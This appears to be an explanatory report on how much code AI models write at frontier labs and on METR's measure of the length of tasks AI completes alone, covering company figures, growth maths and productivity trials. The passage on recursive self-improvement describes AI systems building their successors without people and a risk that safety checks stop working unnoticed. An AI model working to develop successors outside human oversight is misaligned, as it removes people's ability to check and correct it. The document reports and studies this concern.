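# AI-written code at frontier labs and the growing length of tasks AI completes alone

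## What are the two trends, and why do forecasters watch them?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At several of them, AI models now write most of the code. Over the same years, models have also become able to complete increasingly long software tasks without help. The labs report how much of their code the models write, while most of the evidence on task length comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Forecasters follow both trends because much of the work of building an AI model is software work, so models that do it well could speed up the development of their successors.

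### From instruction to merged code

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and carries out the actions the model chooses.

Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the export button in an application has stopped working and asks for a fix. The scaffold passes the instruction to the model, along with context such as a list of the project's files. The model reasons in text about what to do and then names an action, perhaps a search for the code behind the button. The scaffold performs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next action. It may open a file, rewrite a function, run the program, get an error message and rewrite the function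 again. METR researcher David Rein describes this cycle in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and says that models took roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer test tasks of 2025, with a good deal of reasoning before each one. The cycle ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

Code written by AI starts as a proposed change. Software companies keep a shared codebase, and code that has passed review and been added to it is called merged code. AI now does some of the reviewing too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a reviewer running on the company's own model, Claude, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

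Autocomplete, the older form of AI help with programming, guesses the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each guess. Chatbots could produce longer snippets, but according to Anthropic, its staff still copied these into their editors by hand between 2023 and 2025. In both cases, a person ran the program to find out whether it worked. An agent gets that information directly and can act on it, so an engineer can give it a whole problem. The scaffold alone is not enough. Rein told AXRP that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fails completely in such a loop.

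### The AI-written share

The AI-written share is the fraction of a stated body of code that a company attributes to AI, so it depends on which code the company counts. Anthropic counts the lines that its engineers merge into production and credits to Claude those it can trace to Claude. This share had passed 80% by May 2026. Including scripts and experimental code could give a different percentage for the same engineers in the same month. The remaining lines were not all typed by people, because the tracing has gaps and some of those lines come from other automatic tools. A high share does not mean that engineers are uninvolved, since lines count as AI-written even if an engineer chose the problem, redirected the agent halfway through and reviewed the result.

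### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a running record in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, using estimates where there is no reliable record. It then runs a model on the same tasks and calculates the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The stricter 80% time horizon requires an 80% success rate, so it is shorter.

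Rein's example of a task that takes a few seconds is choosing which of a handful of files is likely to contain a password, based on their names. An experienced data scientist takes a few minutes to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table of data. One of the hardest tasks in the 2025 set was to repair a neural network after someone had scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do that decently well.

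A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, though people often misread it as the time an AI system runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent spends forty minutes on a job that takes a skilled person four hours, it has done a four-hour task. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

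"Serial" excludes work that splits easily into parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could finish them in an hour by working at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

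In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days for a person. That figure applies to verifiable tasks, meaning those whose success a tester can check quickly and automatically.

### A growing horizon and a shrinking doubling time

The doubling time is how long it takes the longest measured time horizon to double. It is easy to confuse with the horizon itself because both are lengths of time. The doubling time has shrunk, which means the horizon is growing faster than before. If the doubling time lengthened again next year, the horizon would still grow, but more slowly.

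Doubling times are also hard to compare by eye, and it helps to convert them into growth per year. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then 12/*d* doublings fit into a year, and

yearly growth = 2^(12/*d*).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months for the period from 2019 to 2025. That makes 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings in a year, and 2^1.7 is about 3.3. The current figure from Kinniment and colleagues is about 3.6 months, which makes 3.3 doublings in a year and roughly tenfold growth. The difference compounds, as a model with a one-hour horizon shows:

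| Doubling time | Growth in one year | One-hour horizon after one year | One-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | about 3.3 hours | about 11 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | about 10 hours | about 100 hours |

Yearly growth is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year, so halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth. Even a revision from 4 months to 3 raises growth from 8-fold to 16-fold a year. Because the growth is exponential, charts of the time horizon usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

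### Capability indexes

METR devised the time horizon partly because benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that researchers normally use to compare models, become saturated. Most models do badly on a new benchmark, but some months or years later the best models score close to the maximum, and researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. This makes it hard to compare models released years apart, since a model from 2019 and one from 2026 will rarely have taken the same test at a level that suited both.

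A capability index deals with the same problem in another way, by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. They give every model *m* a capability C_m and every benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b, both on one scale, and suppose that

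score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With the slope α_b at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Where they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores climb from near zero to near the maximum over a short stretch of capability.

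A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that together come closest to reproducing all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible pairings. Overlap between the tests makes up for much of the missing scores. If two models have no benchmark in common but each shares several with a third, the fit can still place all three on the scale.

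The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty, for example, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The ECI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI.

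A single number also hides differences in performance across kinds of task, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Some Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involved images. An index point also means little to anyone who doesn't already know the models at the fixed points. The time horizon is easier to understand because it expresses capability in what Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calls interpretable units.

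It is possible to translate between the two. Using models for which they had both measures, Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

with the horizon in minutes and C on their original scale, not in ECI points. The fit was fairly close (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Under this formula a gain of about 0.19 units doubles the horizon, whatever the starting point. A steady climb on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and forecasters can use index scores to estimate the horizon of a model that METR has not tested.

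### What forecasters want to know

The AI-written share of code indicates how far labs have handed coding to their own models, while the time horizon measures the models' ability on tests. Either could rise without the other. A lab might use a mediocre model for nearly all its routine code, or a model might do very well on tidy test problems while engineers find it of little use in their own work. When both rise together, it is more plausible that models are taking over a substantial part of AI development.

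At its extreme, that process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help people build more capable successors or build them without people. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says it has not reached that stage. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, which then speeds up the research further.

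Software ability matters more to this loop than most other abilities. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's guide for policymakers, argues that the METR chart can be a leading indicator of general AI progress, despite covering a narrow range of tasks, because software engineering is a major part of AI research and development. METR chose these tasks for a related reason. Rein told AXRP that the organisation's main concern is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems contribute most of the work. This could concentrate power in whichever company got there first and leave too little time to notice that the usual safety checks had stopped working.

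Neither trend shows whether the loop would run fast. AI progress also needs computing power and data, and Rein accepts that a shortage of these could hold research back even if skilled labour grew by several orders of magnitude. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit within the labour itself, where the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the speed of the whole. If writing code took half of a research team's time and agents reduced that half to nothing, the team would work only twice as fast. METR has therefore also tried to assess the acceleration itself, with access to internal evidence at one lab, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

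Many forecasts start from the time horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. These forecasters mostly need to know how fast the time horizon is growing. The long-run trend is more important, according to a note written for METR, than the exact horizon of any one model, which is uncertain by a factor of two or more in each direction.

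*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how such a forecast works. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised her median guess to 24 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 50 hours, so forecasts of this kind differ mostly because forecasters assume different doubling times.

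Some critics think the starting point is wrong. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks over messy real work, and that forecasters should now base their forecasts on the data labs have begun to publish about how their own staff use AI.

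## How much of the code at frontier labs does AI write?

The best-known figure labs publish about their own use of AI is the share of their code that AI writes. In autumn 2026, Anthropic put its share above 90%. OpenAI's president had said 80% that spring, and in April Google's chief executive had said 75% of new code. Each company counted for itself, using its own definitions of code and authorship, so the three numbers can't be used to rank them.

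### Anthropic

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. Anthropic says its engineers' code output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. That period ended in September, and in October Amodei said the forecast had come true "on many teams" at Anthropic.

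Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said in posts on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). He said he had submitted 22 pull requests (packages of proposed changes) on one day and 27 the day before, and no longer made even small edits by hand. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code's own code.

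The two estimates for the company differ by up to 30 percentage points. Cherny had good evidence about himself and his team, but people who build a coding agent probably use it more than most of their colleagues. The spokesperson's range is the better guide to the company as a whole, although its width suggests that Anthropic had not settled on one way of counting.

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but the company notes in a footnote that those estimates include scripts and experimental code. In early 2025, the share of merged code was in the low single digits. The early 2025 and May 2026 figures come from the same series, so a change of definition does not explain the rise.

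The latest figure comes from documents Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, and later amended, to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief from 金融界, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal action, so this figure deserves more weight than a post on X. But "contributions" could mean lines or whole changes, and part of the increase from over 80% to over 90% may come from a different way of counting.

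Headlines about the filing were less precise. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) says Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) says it writes 90% of Claude's own code. Readers could take either to mean that Claude wrote 90% of all the code now in the codebase. The September figure covers one month's contributions, and a codebase also includes code remaining from the years when people wrote nearly all of it.

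### OpenAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing 80% of the company's code. He also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* points out that the figure could mean either that AI tools write 80% of the lines OpenAI adds to its codebase, or that AI plays some part in 80% of the code, for instance by completing a line or producing a draft that a person then revises. The second claim is much weaker, since a thirty-line function could count if a programmer accepted one AI suggestion in it.

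Statements by OpenAI's researchers are consistent with AI writing a high share of the code but are not precise enough to give a figure. Nolan reports that one researcher, who posts on X as Roon, said he no longer wrote any code. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had until recently typed everything by hand and refused even autocomplete. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Hvylya summarises, he said that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff instead manage groups of agents from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Staff could still do a fair amount of editing without doing it "all the time".

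As of 11 June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens (pieces of text a model produces) that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, according to Virtualization Review (2026), which was reporting on a study of Codex use. This shows that OpenAI's staff now use AI almost entirely through an agent. It does not show how much of OpenAI's code AI writes, because the figure excludes code that people typed and the tokens can include plans and explanations as well as code.

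The same comparison gave 63.3% for users in other organisations and 16.5% for individual users. Virtualization Review notes that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents, because its workers know the models well and pay little for extra use. Other companies may therefore not look like the labs soon.

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) also uses lines of code changed as one measure of the company's researchers' output. The count includes code written by people and by AI, so it doesn't show what share AI wrote.

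### Google and Microsoft

Google's percentages go back further, and most come from Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In October 2024 he told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. In April 2025 he put the figure at well over 30%, this time describing it as code in which people had accepted AI's suggestions. On 22 April 2026 he said AI generated 75% of new code, which engineers then approved. That was up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

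Google reported every figure in this series, so the upward trend is fairly reliable, but the size of the rise is less certain. "Accepting suggestions" sounds like autocomplete, whereas an agent may write a whole feature before anyone looks at it. Google could have moved from one to the other without saying whether it had changed how it counts.

Pichai's percentages also cover all of Google, including many engineers who work on products such as search and maps rather than AI models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is closer to the lab's own work. It found that some parts of AI research and development are being automated while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

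Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Nolan. Pichai gave a similar figure for Google that month.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Companies calculate the AI-written share of their code differently. They differ in what they count as AI-written and in the total code they compare it with. For the total, Anthropic's May figure includes only merged lines, Google's includes new code across a very large company, and Amodei's claim about "many teams" leaves out the teams that used AI less.

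The reported share depends especially on whether a company counts throwaway code. To find out why a training run crashed, for example, an engineer may have an agent write a dozen scripts to search the logs, then delete them all after reading the answer. An agent can write such code in minutes, including code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A company that counts this code will report a higher share than one that counts only merged code.

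The measured share of AI-written code also depends on whether a lab counts lines or changes. Counted by lines, a 2,000-line file of routine tests has 2,000 times the weight of a one-line fix that took an engineer all day to find, though each counts as one change. If agents write most of the long, routine files and people make many of the short, difficult fixes, AI's share will be higher by lines than by changes.

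The top of the fraction, the amount of AI-written code, depends on how a company credits code that both a person and an AI model worked on (the attribution problem). If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites a third of it, the company could credit the agent with the whole function, credit it with the remaining two-thirds, or count the function separately as joint work.

Automatic records do not reliably show how much code AI wrote. Version-control software, which stores the history of a codebase, can show who last changed each line. By that measure, an engineer who renames a variable counts as the author of every line in which it appears, and an agent that tidies the spacing in an old file counts as the author of code that someone typed years earlier. If an engineer pastes a model's output into a file and submits it under their own name, the record may contain no trace of AI.

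A hypothetical week of work shows how much these choices can change the result. A team merges 10,000 lines of code, of which its agent drafted 8,000 and its engineers typed 2,000. Before merging, the engineers also rewrote 2,000 of the agent's lines. The agent wrote another 30,000 lines of scripts and experiments, which the team used and then deleted.

| What the team counts as AI-written | AI-written lines | Lines in total | AI-written share |
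|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that the agent wrote and nobody rewrote | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines that the agent drafted | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| All lines that the agent drafted, merged or not | 38,000 | 40,000 | 95% |

All three percentages are accurate. The 60% and 80% rows cover the same merged code and differ only in attribution. The difference between 80% and 95% comes from the deleted scripts.

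Older, non-AI tools that generate standard files automatically also complicate the count. If such a tool had produced 1,000 of the 2,000 lines that the team credited to its engineers, the agent would have drafted 8,000 of the 9,000 lines written by a person or an AI model, or 89% instead of 80%. Anthropic includes tool-generated lines in its total, which is one reason it calls its own 80% figure conservative.

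Anthropic's figures for late 2026 suggest that people typed little of the remainder. 金融界 reports, from the same filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the two figures cover the same code and engineers had typed a tenth of it by hand, each would have typed about four and a half times as much per day as the average engineer contributed in 2024, which is hard to believe. Either Claude's share was well above 90%, or most of the rest came from other tools and from AI-written lines that Anthropic could not trace.

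### Did Amodei's forecast come true?

According to The Information, Amodei's forecast was about "all code". If we take that literally, to mean code everywhere, he was far off. Nolan cites a study in *Science* from January 2026, four months after the forecast period ended. It found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The share was lower in other countries.

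The software company Sonar asked 1,149 people who write code or manage developers about their work in 2025. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed, EconoTimes reports. That is less than half of the 90% Amodei predicted, even though it includes code that AI only assisted with. Neither source measures the whole industry, but both figures are so far below 90% that better data would be unlikely to show the forecast was right.

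If Amodei meant only Anthropic's merged code, his forecast missed by less. The spokesperson's range in January 2026 still started at 70%, and Anthropic claimed only "more than 80%" for May. Its count leaves out some of Claude's lines, so the true share was higher. But the forecast required the share to pass 90% by September 2025, seven months after it was in the low single digits, and Anthropic has published no evidence that it did.

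Amodei's forecast looks more accurate if scripts and experimental code count. By mid-2026, Anthropic's leaders estimated the share on that basis at 90% or more. In the invented week, throwaway code raised the share by 15 points. A similar effect could have taken Anthropic past 90% long before its merged code did, possibly even within the period Amodei forecast. But the leaders' figures are only estimates, and they do not show the share in September 2025.

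Amodei was probably right about "many teams" by October 2025. The main evidence is his own word, but Cherny's account supports it, since Cherny had stopped writing code by about November. This is also the weakest version of the claim, because some teams in a large company will always be well above its average. Amodei's original forecast was not limited to certain teams.

Amodei's prediction was about a year too early for code contributions across his own company. He allowed six months at most, but the first company-wide figure above 90% in a formal disclosure is for September 2026, eighteen months after he spoke. He was right that the share would rise very steeply, but his date would have misled anyone who used it to plan hiring or regulation.

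### Why a share near 100% stops being informative

A share cannot exceed 100%, so it moves less and less as AI writes more. If *r* is the number of AI-written lines for every line from any other source, then

AI-written share = *r*/(1 + *r*).

The AI-written share of Google's code rose from 25% to 50% in the year to autumn 2025, and to 75% about half a year later. Each rise roughly tripled the ratio of AI-written lines to other lines, which went from 1:3 to 1:1 and then to 3:1. From 90%, another tripling would lift the share only to about 96%, and the next one to about 99%.

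Forecasters could instead follow the ratio of AI-written lines to other lines, which has no upper limit, but small attribution errors change it a lot when AI's share is close to 100%. A share of 98% means 49 AI-written lines for each line not written by AI. If the true share is between 97% and 99%, the ratio is between about 32 and 99. Anthropic describes gaps in its own attribution, so an error of only one point either way would be a good result.

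Even a perfectly measured share of AI-written code would not show how much human help the model needed. One engineer might specify every function and check each in turn, while another might describe a goal in two sentences and come back the next day. If neither types any code, the AI-written share is 100% for both, although the second engineer has handed over far more of the work.

The AI-written share of Cherny's own code reached 100% in late 2025 and could rise no further. The longest measured time horizon grew several-fold during 2026, but any effect of that improvement on his work would not show up in this share. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI-written code matches theirs in quality, and the share would then be just as uninformative for the whole company.

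Anthropic now also estimates how much of its model research and development Claude leads, a measure with more room to rise than the AI-written share of code. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from almost none in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic did about 90% of this work "in collaboration" with Claude, meaning that Claude could do large parts of it under close direction. The 90% figure is similar to the AI-written share of code and has nearly as little room to rise, but it measures research and development, only some of which is coding.

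## Does more AI-written code mean faster work?

Engineers at frontier labs produce far more code than they did two years ago, but the gain in useful work is smaller and much harder to measure. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Estimates of how much more people get done with AI range from about 1.4 times to 4 times, and most come from surveys or economic models. Experiments have been inconclusive, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

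### Code, tasks and value

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow web page, and the agent writes 600 lines where a person would have written 200. The engineer has produced three times as much code but finished only one task. If hardly anyone visits the page, the fix has little value. Labs mostly publish figures on code because a computer can count it. Finished tasks are harder to count because they differ so much in size, and value is a matter of judgement.

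AI also changes which tasks people take on. METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work, and shows that these effects can differ widely. If an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in 20 minutes, and building it by hand would have taken ten hours, AI made the engineer 30 times faster on that task. But the engineer would never have spent ten hours on a dashboard. If it is worth about as much as an hour of ordinary work, the engineer produced only three times as much value in those 20 minutes as they would have without AI.

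Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The drop in errors is a real benefit, but Anthropic didn't save four years of an engineer's salary, because by its own account the work would not have happened without Claude.

### Anthropic's output per engineer

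Merged lines per engineer per day stayed level at Anthropic from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts the figure at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 8 times in the second quarter. The average covers everyone who has contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a salesperson who tries Claude Code and merges a few lines would lower it.

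The October filing that 金融界 reported on gives a third-quarter figure of over 45 times the 2024 level. If this figure belongs to the same series as the earlier ones, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold in the two quarters before. Output would then have doubled about every five weeks during the third quarter.

Better models and larger teams of agents could explain part of such a jump. So could a wider definition of code, for instance if the filing includes scripts that engineers never merged. The word "contributed" doesn't make clear which definition the filing uses, since Anthropic has also used it for merged code. The rise from 8 to 45 isn't a sound basis for extrapolation until the company publishes figures for both quarters under one definition.

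Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but an agent can still write long-winded code unasked. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' finished changes added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa, who reports this range, cautions that models have changed a great deal since.

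### What eight times the code could mean for research

Kwa tries to work out how much more research an Anthropic researcher produces, given that each now merges eight times as much code. The simplest version of his model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics for output that needs more than one ingredient:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor

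*U* = *M*^β.

With *M* at 8 and β at one half, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a moderate degree of substitution, in which extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments or reading results. Kwa therefore also uses a more general function with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. At a low σ, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. At a high σ they are more like butter and margarine. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, then

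*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

When *M* is 8, σ hardly affects researcher output, which comes out between 2.75 and 2.91 times the old level. With σ at 2, researchers increase the share of their time spent coding from half to 83%. Some of the extra code comes from those extra hours, so AI need only have made each hour of coding 4.8 times as productive. With σ at 0.5, they cut coding to 17% of their time, so AI must have made each remaining hour 23 times as productive. The differences in coding time and hourly productivity nearly cancel in their effect on total output.

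Kwa points out that this is a mathematical coincidence. It happens because 8 is close to *e*², about 7.4, where the effect of σ is smallest. Putting the filing's 45 into the same equations shows how quickly the agreement disappears:

| Elasticity σ | Researcher output if code rises 8-fold | Researcher output if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
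| 2 | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

So even if the figure of 45 is accurate and comparable, it tells us less about researchers' output than the figure of 8 did.

The model is also inconsistent with the simplest form of Amdahl's law. Under that law, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output, so they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Either much of the new code is worth little, or code can replace some of the other work, for instance when a researcher tests five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

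Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. He describes colleagues at METR who use agents to diagram a project's dependencies, or to redo its whole statistical method as a single sanity check. His rough central estimate is that AI code is also 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code puts researcher output at 1.8 to 2.1 times the old level. His overall guess is that coding agents alone raise output to about 2.5 times the old level.

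That is a reasonable estimate, but it depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at one half after asking people what seemed plausible. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the simple formula gives 1.9 times, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa says he is very uncertain about this and that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic could make the range much narrower by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents.

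### OpenAI's agents and experiments

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' total working time. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers the company's November report.

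An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours, summed across all the agents a researcher has running, including those started by other agents. Four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours would reach that total. The figure measures running time, so it does not mean that a researcher gets three extra days of research done each day. An agent that spends the night retrying a broken command adds a full workday to the total, while a better model that finishes the same job in ten minutes adds almost nothing.

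Spending on agents has also risen. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. People at the company presumably think the agents are worth having, but OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so the figures are weak evidence of how carefully researchers weigh the cost.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than running time. In August 2026, OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since its data began in January 2025. Researchers are also contributing code faster. But OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, and a researcher with more chips can run more experiments with or without an agent. More experiments also may not lead to more discoveries if they are easy to start and people choose them less carefully.

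A drop in requests for technical help may be more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help have also dropped, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Researchers seem to be getting past these problems without waiting for a colleague, which saves time on work they had to do anyway.

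Epoch AI studied OpenAI from outside, using the public code of its coding tool Codex. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce each of 7,524 merged changes. It then added up the estimated hours for each day that each of 41 core contributors worked. The total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of those days in the second quarter of 2025, 0.7% in the third quarter, and 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

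On three-quarters of the days in spring 2026, however, the estimate was below 12 hours. Even people who build a coding agent usually merged no more in a day than they could have written by hand in one very long day, though they may have done other work outside this repository. The estimates are also rough. For the median change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler.

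### METR's trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can avoid many of these problems. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. Each developer listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

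The slowdown finding is now out of date. The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of around an hour and a half, compared with up to 27 hours today, and developers had little practice with agents. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed remains more relevant, because much of the evidence on productivity still comes from surveys.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February, along with a warning not to rely on them.

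| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect. METR also thinks the averages are too low, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

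Some of the tasks that developers did submit are also missing from the data. Several developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Agents also made it unclear what to time. If a developer fixed two bugs by hand at two hours each, the work would take four hours. With an agent on each bug, each fix would take two and a half hours from start to finish, but the developer could handle them side by side and finish both in that time. Timing each task separately would show AI slowing the developer down, even though the two fixes together took an hour and a half less.

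METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of the winter's work, is more confident and refers to "material acceleration". The more cautious conclusion fits the data better. METR may well be right about the direction of the bias, but its trial missed the most enthusiastic AI users and so could not measure how much they gain.

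METR listed several ways to fix the study's design. It could pay more and run shorter, more intense experiments so that fewer people drop out. It could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, though even more AI enthusiasts might then refuse to join. Or METR could choose the tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the work they most want AI for.

### A trial of two models on one task

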